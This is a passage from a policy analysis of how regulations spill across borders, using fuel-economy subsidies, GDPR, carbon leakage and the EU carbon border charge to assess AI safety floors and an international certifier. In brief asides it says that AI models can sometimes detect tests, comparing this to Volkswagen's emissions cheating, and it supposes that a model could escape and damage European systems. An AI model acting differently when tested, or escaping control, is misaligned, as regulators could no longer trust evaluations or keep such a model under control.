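The best causal evidence comes from Japan, though it concerns a fuel-economy subsidy, not a minimum standard. From 2009, the Japanese government gave buyers of sufficiently efficient cars about $700 to $1,500, or 5 to 10 percent of the average new car's price. Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026), in *Global Policy Spillovers*, looked at cars that Japanese companies sold in the United States and compared models they also sold in Japan with models they didn't. Only the models also sold in Japan could qualify for the subsidy.

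Until 2009, fuel economy followed the same trend in models sold only in the United States and in those also sold in Japan. Afterwards, the models also sold in Japan improved by 8.65 percent relative to the others. The same models improved by 25.2 percent in Japan, so about a third of the improvement reached American buyers, although no American law required it.

The change saved roughly 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the United States and 0.34 million in Japan, because Americans bought more of these cars and drove each one about three and a half times as far. When Ito and colleagues also accounted for competing carmakers' responses, the total saving was still about four times the saving in Japan alone.

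American carmakers sold very few cars in Japan, and their models showed no detectable response. Among the Japanese makers, the effect was strongest for models built mostly in one place and weakest for models whose Japanese and American versions already differed. Siegmann and Anderljung expected Chinese AI rules to be less likely to change what companies sell elsewhere, because companies often make separate products for China already. A frontier model is usually more like a car built in one place, since the developer trains it once and offers it in many countries.

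### Websites after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers foreign websites that target people in the EU. It raised the maximum fine from between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country, to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before that date to six months after it. They counted how many outside companies' servers each site contacted when a page loaded. A news page might contact one server to load advertisements and another to count readers, and each contact can pass on information about the visitor. Some servers also leave a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same person later.

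| Where the site is | Where its visitors are | Does the GDPR apply? | Immediate change in outside servers contacted | Change in those that leave cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row shows the de facto Brussels effect. Websites with no legal duty to change still changed, by a little under a third as much as European sites with European visitors. But by mid-November 2018 the sites in the bottom row were contacting more outside servers than before the law. Their use of cookies had also recovered by October, then fell again in all four groups at about the time Apple and Firefox began blocking tracking cookies.

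The GDPR took effect for everybody on the same day, leaving no clean comparison group, so Peukert and colleagues are cautious about attributing the drop to it, though the timing makes other explanations unlikely. The drop could still have come from fear of fines rather than the cost of running two versions, because a foreign site couldn't be sure whether a regulator would decide that it targeted Europeans. Small sites changed the most, and they were probably the least able to pay for a legal opinion. If fear of fines was the cause, a vaguely worded AI law might make foreign developers more careful at first, until they learned that nobody would enforce it against them.

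Some American publishers, including the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, instead blocked European visitors when the law took effect, while USA Today gave them a separate version of its site with very little tracking. American newspapers like these earn almost nothing from European readers, and a website can easily detect which country a visitor is in. AI companies have also temporarily kept products out of Europe, but a leading developer would lose far more by staying away permanently.

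The law also shifted market share towards Google, the largest company. The number of websites using its services fell by a little over 2 percent, but its competitors in advertising and analytics lost proportionally more. Google's share of the overall market for these web services rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent. Its share of analytics, which measures a site's visitors, rose by 1.4 points from 39.4 percent.

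Concentration in the market rose by 1.7 percent on a standard index. An earlier study by Johnson and colleagues, which Peukert and colleagues cite, found a 17 percent increase. The earlier study covered only the most popular sites in each country and a shorter period, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both studies found an increase.

The GDPR bound Google as well, so this was not leakage. Google could presumably afford the lawyers and engineers more easily than a small advertising company could. An AI safety floor might likewise help a large American developer against a start-up in Paris, even though both would have to do the same tests.

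### How much carbon leaks

The EU has put a price on industrial carbon dioxide since 2005. Under its Emissions Trading System, or ETS, a factory must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits, and the EU limits the number of allowances. A steel mill in India doesn't need allowances, so European industry warned that production and its emissions would move abroad.

Economists measure this as

leakage rate = rise in foreign emissions ÷ fall in home emissions

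If domestic emissions fall by 100 units and foreign emissions rise by 14 as a result, leakage is 14 percent, and world emissions fall by 86 units. At 100 percent leakage, the policy would not reduce world emissions.

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 estimates of leakage from 25 modelling studies, and their average was also 14 percent. Most were between 5 and 25 percent. When the regulating countries also charged for the carbon in their imports, the average was 6 percent, and some models forecast negative leakage, meaning that foreign emissions would fall too. With all other assumptions held constant, the border charge reduced forecast leakage by 6 percentage points.

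In the models, leakage was higher when the regulating countries set a tougher target and lower when more countries took part. A border charge can't stop all of it, because when Europe burns less coal and oil, world prices for those fuels fall and other countries burn more.

Studies of actual outcomes have mostly found less leakage than the models forecast. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, examined the carbon embodied in traded goods and found no evidence that the ETS had caused leakage. Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers in the scheme with similar ones outside it. According to Mirova's summary of the study, *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, the regulated companies cut emissions by 14 percent in the scheme's first phase and 16 percent in its second, with no detectable loss of jobs or output.

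Böning, di Nino and Folger disagree in *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border*. They compared regulated and unregulated industries inside and outside Europe from 2005 to 2018. They found that the ETS lowered EU emissions by about 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year, but that emissions from the same industries rose elsewhere and offset the reduction. Foreign-owned companies in Europe seemed better able than domestic ones to switch to carbon-intensive supplies from abroad, especially as allowances became more expensive.

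Heavy industry in China grew enormously during those years for reasons that had little to do with Europe. Böning and colleagues control for trends in each industry, but they may still attribute some of that growth to the ETS. The French study has a closer comparison group, though it covers only one country and ends in 2012. Leakage was probably small in the early years, but this is less certain for the period since, when carbon prices have been much higher.

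### What free allowances hid

The ETS has never charged most heavy industry for all its emissions. As López Hernández (2026) explains in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, factories exposed to foreign competition get free allowances up to a benchmark based on the cleanest tenth of plants making the same product.

Suppose a mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, the benchmark is 1.6 tonnes, and an allowance costs €80. The mill gets 1.6 allowances free and buys 0.4, so it pays €32 per tonne of steel. Without free allowances it would pay €160. It still saves €80 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids, but the carbon price gives it only a fifth as much reason to move abroad.

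Carbon Market Watch's *Era of European industry free lunches needs to stop* (2026) reports that industry as a whole received more free allowances between 2013 and 2025 than it needed to cover its emissions. Companies could sell the surplus, or charge customers for allowances the companies had received for free. Carbon Market Watch campaigns against free allowances, but economists had already raised the same problem in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2013), which concluded that the EU was substantially overcompensating companies for the risk that they would leave.

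Free allowances may therefore explain much of the low leakage. Moving a steel mill is also expensive, and the carbon price was low for many of the years economists have studied. Their finding that few companies left is weak evidence about what a more expensive rule would do.

A government could compensate AI developers in a similar way by paying for their safety tests or lending them computing power. This would reduce the cost of meeting a safety floor, but it wouldn't shorten a three-month hold on a release.

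### Charging for carbon at the border

The EU is replacing free allowances with a carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). It covers imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). Importers owe the charge on goods imported since January 2026, but they can't buy the certificates to pay it until 1 February 2027 (Silva, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, 2026).

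The charge works roughly like this:

charge = (emissions − benchmark × free share) × carbon price − carbon price paid abroad

The free share is the part of the benchmark that European mills still get free, so importers get a matching discount. The table uses the invented steel mill from above and the free shares in current law, and assumes the benchmark and the €80 price stay the same.

| Year | Free share | Emissions to pay for, per tonne of steel | Charge |
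|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 0.44 tonnes | €35 |
| 2028 | 90% | 0.56 tonnes | €45 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 1.18 tonnes | €94 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 1.58 tonnes | €126 |
| 2034 | 0% | 2 tonnes | €160 |

An importer pays the same amount as a European mill with the same emissions, so making steel in a country without a carbon price gives no advantage in Europe.

The last term of the formula gives foreign governments a reason to set a carbon price, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the Commission's rules explicitly recognise Turkey's trading system. The deduction is a stronger incentive to copy a rule than anything in the EU AI Act, under which a developer that has done safety tests for its own government gets no refund from the AI Office.

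Exporters can also respond to the charge without making much of their production cleaner. China's exports to Europe under the charge include 2.5 million tonnes of flat steel, only 0.8 percent of the country's production, according to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026). If Chinese companies exported goods of average carbon intensity, their annual charges would reach €1,385 million once the scheme was fully in force. If they sent Europe their cleanest goods, the charges would fall to €303 million, and they could even gain €147 million overall because prices in Europe would rise. The rest of China's steel could stay as dirty as before. An AI developer could similarly offer Europe its most carefully tested model and sell less carefully tested ones elsewhere.

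European exporters have the opposite problem. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026), warns that the charge equalises costs only inside the EU. As the EU phases out free allowances, a German mill will pay for carbon on steel it sells in Brazil, where its competitors may pay nothing. A safety floor with a market-access condition would put firm A at the same disadvantage to firm C outside the regulated market.

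In July 2026 the Commission proposed restoring 15 percent of the withdrawn free allowances from 2028 and delaying the end of free allowances until 2038, according to ICAP, a network of governments with carbon markets. The Commission cited the remaining risk of leakage, according to Carbon Brief's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*. France, Germany, Spain and Estonia had already complained that stricter benchmarks would add to costs at a time of extraordinary energy prices and global competition.

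So the fear of foreign competition can weaken a rule even when most studies have found little leakage. But the EU has also strengthened the rule. On 1 December 2026 its negotiators provisionally agreed that from January 2028 the border charge would cover 417 more products, made largely of iron, steel or aluminium with only minor processing. Without this extension, a company could avoid the charge on steel by importing simple steel parts. AI regulators face a similar problem when a company buys a finished product built on a foreign model that the company could not have bought directly.

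### Checking how something was made

California's inspectors could measure a car's exhaust on a test stand, but inspecting a steel beam doesn't reveal how much carbon dioxide the mill released, so the EU relies on verifiers who visit foreign plants. If an exporter has no verified figure, the EU applies a default value. Neder notes that for small exporters of flat steel, using the default can cost less than collecting the data.

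Inspectors certifying AI at the border would find the safety of its training much harder to check than carbon emissions, because safety has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. A developer's training methods are also among its most valuable secrets, and the Chinese government might refuse to let foreign inspectors see them. Officials can test the finished model, but those tests won't show whether thieves could copy its weights or whether the developer used an unsafe version in its own research.

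The idea of a default value could still be useful. A regulator could treat a model as dangerous until its developer supplied good evidence that it wasn't, which would put the burden of proof on the company that has the records.

Product tests can also mislead. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Regulators took years to catch the company. AI models can sometimes detect tests too, even if their developers did not intend it.

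### When a leak can outweigh the rule

A carbon policy with 14 percent leakage still achieves 86 percent of its purpose, but the benefits of an AI safety floor might not fall in proportion to leakage.

Suppose that firms A, B and C each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent

A floor then cuts the risk from A and B to 1 percent each, a combined fall of 18 percentage points. If C carries on as before, the total risk is about 12 percent. If 14 percent of the reduction leaks to C, C's own risk rises to about 12.5 percent and the total to 14 percent, so the floor is still well worth having.

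But suppose the floor causes A to lose its lead to C, which does no safety work and, with the most powerful models, now has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 31 percent, which is worse than with no floor. C's risk has risen by 20 points while the risk from A and B has fallen by 18, so the leakage rate is 111 percent.

Branger and Quirion note that carbon leakage could in theory exceed 100 percent if foreign production is dirtier, but the estimates they collected are far below that. Nobody has a comparable set of estimates for AI. The numbers in this example are invented. C would overtake A only if the delay exceeded A's lead, so a country with a long lead can learn more from the carbon studies than one whose lead is nearly gone.

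### Harm from products that are never imported

The people whom car and privacy rules were meant to protect got much of the benefit directly from the products sold to them. California's emissions limits cleaned the air in Los Angeles even if the same manufacturer sold dirtier cars in Texas, and the GDPR can protect a reader in Lyon even if an American site tracks everybody in Chicago.

Carbon is a closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms Europe equally wherever a factory emits it. The EU can put a carbon price on the steel it imports, but not on the much larger amount of steel that China uses at home. Similarly, an AI model used only inside China could escape and damage computer systems in Europe, and a criminal could attack a European hospital with a model never sold in Europe.

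Climate damage builds up over decades from the emissions of many factories, so governments have time to tighten a weak carbon rule or bring more countries into it. A single sufficiently dangerous AI model could cause harm before governments finished negotiating such changes.

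## Proposals to tie market access to safety abroad

Like the EU's carbon border charge, a market-access condition for AI doesn't apply to what a country makes and uses only at home. Some researchers therefore want governments to assess a country's AI regulation as a whole, and to restrict trade in AI with countries whose regulation they find inadequate.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the main proposal of this kind, an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse goods with AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain, and could stop selling that country AI chips and other inputs.

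### How a country would get certified

1. Member governments agree on minimum standards, with advice from companies and researchers.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator inspects developers and data centres.
3. The international body audits the country, checking both what the law requires and whether officials can enforce it.
4. The body certifies the country or withholds the certificate.
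5. Other members apply their trade restrictions to any country without one.

The standards might require licences for companies that train large models, for each model that takes more than 10²⁴ operations, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A developer would have to describe a model to its regulator before training it, and a data centre couldn't rent computing power to anyone without a licence. The suggested threshold of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the EU's, low enough to cover DeepSeek's V3.

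Firm C, the foreign developer from the earlier examples, can avoid the EU AI Act by staying out of Europe, but if its own government required a licence, C would need one even for a model it used only for research. Other companies in C's country would press their government to require that licence, because even a carmaker that had never trained a frontier model could lose its foreign customers if the government failed to regulate C.

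A country without enough experts could ask the international body to inspect its developers. That would be cheaper than setting up a new agency, and other countries might trust the results more. Trager and colleagues cite a comparison by Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who said a lift inspection would be less credible if the building's owner did it.

### What the plan borrows from aviation, shipping and finance

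| International body | What it checks | What a country risks if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well countries oversee aviation | Bans on its airlines in major markets |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether countries apply shipping rules | Delays, detention or refusal of its ships in foreign ports |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Laws against money laundering, and how well they work | A place on a public "black" or "grey" list |

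These bodies depend on national governments to impose most penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, and can bar a country's airlines if its regulator doesn't. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers in 2019. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of that improvement. The share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but it is hard to measure how much this reduced money laundering. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of international treaties, which found that most had failed to produce their intended effects and that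 those with trade or finance provisions were much more likely to succeed.

Blocking market access is harder for an AI model than for an airline, because an airline has to land in Frankfurt to serve it, while a customer there can download a model from anywhere. It is even harder to tell whether a supplier used a banned model to design a pump. The Forest Stewardship Council has a similar problem with wood. Its inspectors can't tell from a plank which forest it came from, so they follow the paperwork from one certified company to the next. To track AI use the same way, a carmaker would need records of which models its suppliers and their suppliers had used.

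Governments would have to decide whether to ban only AI products or also goods that AI had helped to make. Many exporters in an uncertified country would hardly notice the narrower ban. The threat of a broader ban would soon cover most of the country's exports, but few governments would be willing to carry it out.

### Whether it pays to join

In a stronger version of the plan, a country must enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Normally each government would rather let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but a government that left enforcement to others would lose its own access to members' markets.

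But a new member would then have to give up AI from every country outside the scheme:

gain from joining = value of members' markets + value of members' AI − cost of complying − value of outsiders' AI

Suppose country D has no frontier developer. Each year it earns €3 billion from selling goods that contain AI to the United States, €2 billion from sales to China and €3 billion from sales elsewhere. The chips and models it imports are worth €6 billion a year if they come from the United States, €2 billion if from China and €1 billion if from elsewhere. Complying would cost €1 billion. All these figures are invented.

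| Who else is in the scheme | Members' markets | Members' AI | Cost of complying | Outsiders' AI | D's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Everyone but China | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Everyone but the United States | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Everyone but those two | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | −5 |

*(€ billion a year)*

D would willingly join a scheme without China but would barely gain from one without the United States. If both countries stayed out, D would lose €5 billion a year because it would have to stop using nearly all the best models and chips.

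If D didn't have to refuse outsiders' AI, it would gain €3 billion even with both countries outside. So requiring members to refuse outsiders' AI could keep a small scheme from forming, although it would help hold a large one together. Trager and colleagues see a related danger later on. If an important market left, others might follow, or the scheme might be reduced to its weaker version.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter article by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with perhaps just a few major players and drawing others in through trade. If those players didn't include the United States, they would probably do better to start with the weaker version and make enforcement compulsory once the United States joined.

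China is a harder case than D. Threatening to withhold advanced chips has little force against a country that already can't buy the best ones legally, but offering to sell them might be very attractive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would restrict exports of large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that inspectors hadn't found compliant. For this to work as an incentive, the United States would have to let China buy the chips if it complied. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. China would gain much less from complying if it passed every audit and still couldn't buy the chips.

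The United States would be difficult to pressure through chips because American companies design most of the best ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them, and ASML, a Dutch one, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But Taiwan depends on American military support and is very unlikely to cut off American customers. Restricting access to European customers is a more realistic form of pressure.

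### Trade law and protectionism

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a disguise for protecting their own industry. It is debatable how far these rules apply to AI. If they do, a government may have to show that its restriction was necessary. WTO judges would consider:

1. how important the aim is;
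2. how much the restriction contributes to it;
3. how much trade it prevents;
4. whether the government could reasonably have used a milder measure.

Preventing a catastrophe is important, but tying market access to safety abroad could still cause disputes. Suppose the EU banned a harmless translation app because its developer's country had no certificate. That country would argue that the EU could have tested the app instead. The EU could reply that testing the app reveals nothing about the dangerous models its developer keeps in the laboratory. But safety exceptions usually apply to the finished product, and lawyers can disagree about whether they also cover how a company made it.

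Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably be allowed under WTO rules if they reduced the risk and followed internationally agreed standards. A standard that a dozen allies wrote for themselves would presumably carry less weight. WTO agreements also have security exceptions, which let a government take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. These exceptions would make a ban easier to defend, but other countries could also use them to ban AI developed in the member countries.

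A country may be able to justify restricting market access even if scientists disagree about the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) accepts that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before they have scientific certainty, doesn't release them from their trade obligations. But it cites a WTO ruling on asbestos, in which the judges held that a country may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if the scientists are qualified and respected. Many respected scientists believe that people could lose control of AI.

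Such proposals would still raise suspicions of protectionism. Europe has few frontier developers, and they would gain many customers from a ban on uncertified American models. A government with a vote in the international body might also refuse to certify a rival for reasons unrelated to safety. Trager and colleagues would give board seats to countries with and without frontier developers, and to outside experts, which might make such abuse harder.

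### Checking what happens inside a laboratory

Under this plan, American officials would inspect OpenAI, Chinese officials would inspect Moonshot, and the international body would audit both regulators. Each developer's secrets would stay in its own country, but the American and Chinese governments would have to trust each other's inspectors about the technology in which they most want to beat each other. Either government could tell its regulator to approve a dangerous project that it wanted finished quickly.

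The auditors could use sources besides what regulators told them. The international body could keep a register of AI chips and compare it with the training that countries declared. It could also accept intelligence from governments, as the IAEA began to do after the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. To reassure governments that shared intelligence, the IAEA let only a few of its staff see it.

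Some checks don't require access to a developer's methods. If a model trained with 10²³ operations does as well on tests as older models that took 10²⁴, its developer has found a way to train models ten times more efficiently. Regulators could see, without learning how the new method worked, that the licensing threshold was too high. The developer's own government might object even to this check, because rivals would learn that such a method existed.

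A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies less on national regulators. The treaty's own technical staff would get supervised access to data, with access logs and protections against copying, and could refuse permission for a training run if their access was inadequate. They would be harder to fool than auditors who saw only a regulator's work. But they would also learn more secrets, and the countries with the most advanced developers would be the least willing to let them in.

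### Countries that could refuse

An outsider could retaliate. In the example without the United States, D gains only €1 billion a year by joining, so an American tariff that cost it half of the €3 billion it earns there would turn the gain into a loss. President Trump has already threatened tariffs over other countries' technology rules. Members could agree to respond together, which would protect D better than responding alone, but each would then risk a trade war over another member's exports.

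Large countries may also be able to do without the members' markets. The Soviet Union traded relatively little with the West and stayed out of ICAO until 1970. The United States and China each have their own developers and hundreds of millions of customers. If both stayed out, the scheme would cover only countries that train very few frontier models.

Countries might still have reasons to join. American developers that already had to follow strict rules at home would want foreign competitors to face them too, and similar reasoning seems to have helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A bad accident in one country could also frighten investors and customers everywhere, as nuclear accidents have done. But these are reasons to want rules that everybody follows, so they don't help much if a country thinks its rival will cheat.

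A government that wants AI mainly for its armed forces may not care much about lost exports. The plan exempts AI that governments build directly for military or intelligence use. Schwab and colleagues found similar exemptions in many countries' laws, including the EU AI Act, and note that the rules for military AI are often unpublished. A government could therefore put its most dangerous project under military control, and civilian auditors would have no right to see it.

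Trager and colleagues defend the exemption for military AI because private companies lead the development of AI, and because arms control is slow and often fails. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, and the US government about $3 billion. Civilian rules would also make some military AI safer, since armed forces buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers. But governments might also resist slowing down civilian models if they came to see them as the source of their military strength.

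### What governments were proposing in late 2026

Governments proposed several international agreements on AI in the autumn of 2026. As published, none would close a market to a country with weak rules.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish and Norwegian leaders launched in September, calls for mandatory tests, with independent evaluators, before companies deploy a model. It also calls on governments to share reports of serious incidents and coordinate their standards. Members of the United Nations would "explore" an institution that could set standards, help verify that countries followed them, and call governments together when AI passed certain levels of ability. Such an institution could do much of what the certification plan needs, but the text includes no penalty for a country that ignores it.

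Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed at first. Within days, the number of countries had reached 26, without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The early signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and the Netherlands. Together they have a large market and control some important parts of the chip supply chain, so they could apply real pressure by making access conditional.

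In a declaration made in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Such a pledge might reassure companies that were already inclined to cooperate, but they would risk little beyond their reputation by breaking it.

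The EU is seeking a worldwide agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, officials in Brussels thought an agreement was more likely after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Three nonprofits asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. The EU's AI Act already sets a condition for market access, but it applies to each developer that sells in Europe, whatever the developer's own government requires.

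Britain wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people should be able to control AI, governments and the public should hear about the risks, independent experts should check how developers manage them, and AI should do good and be kept from bad actors. The government's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Whether those standards lead to anything binding will depend heavily on the two leading countries in AI, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs the support of both.

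At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reported the phrase as "globalist regulation". If he objects only to global rules, he might still accept an American safety floor. Under either version, he seems unlikely to support an international certifier.

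President Xi, by contrast, called for the two countries to work together on AI's security risks and keep it under human control, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Calling for cooperation is easier than letting foreign auditors examine China's regulators. Days before the summit, the United States had moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Washington is evidently willing to restrict what other countries may do with AI chips, but its aim here was to control who used them rather than to improve safety.

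### Floors that depend on what rivals do

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. This resembles a trigger, a national duty that takes effect or becomes stricter only if rivals adopt an equivalent one, whereas a fixed floor stays the same whatever rivals do. A trigger can also loosen rules, as in the AI Futures Project's suggestion that the United States relax its rules if China speeds up.

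The case for a trigger is that it gives a rival something in return for regulating. If the United States has already restrained its developers, China can benefit without restraining its own. If the American restraint depends on China's, Beijing has to choose between rules for both countries and rules for neither. It may prefer rules for both, even if its first choice would have been rules for the Americans alone.

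A trigger is dangerous if the rival doesn't respond. In the earlier example of firms A, B and C, the chance of a catastrophe was 27 percent without rules and 12 percent with a fixed floor that bound only A and B. If C's government adopted the same floor, the chance would fall to about 3 percent. Suppose it would do so only in exchange for A and B's restraint, with probability *p*, and that otherwise nobody would have any rules. The trigger is then safer than the fixed floor if

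3*p* + 27(1 − *p*) < 12

which requires *p* to be more than about 63 percent. Few people would be that confident about either Washington or Beijing at the moment. But if a fixed floor would cost A its lead to a reckless C, which raised the chance to 31 percent in the earlier example, the trigger would be safer even if C's government never responded.

Whether a duty should be conditional depends on how it affects a country's lead. A country gains little by making incident reporting or protection against theft conditional, because these duties barely slow its developers and protect its citizens whatever China does. A limit on the speed of research is more suitable as a conditional duty, because it could cause the country to lose its lead and would be valuable to offer in a negotiation. The drawback of this mixture is that each duty a country adopts unconditionally leaves it with less to offer.

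Triggers that depend on other countries' commitments can also leave every country waiting for the others to act. In 2007 the EU promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent by 2020, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never adopted the higher target. The 20 percent target still applied, whereas a country that postpones its whole AI law until others agree has no part of it in force until then.

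Somebody also has to decide whether a rival's rules are equivalent to a country's own. China could say that its chatbot tests satisfied an American trigger, although those tests don't cover biological weapons. If the trigger could relax American rules, American developers would have a reason to exaggerate weaknesses in Chinese rules. An international certifier could judge equivalence more neutrally, even if no country used its certificates to restrict trade.
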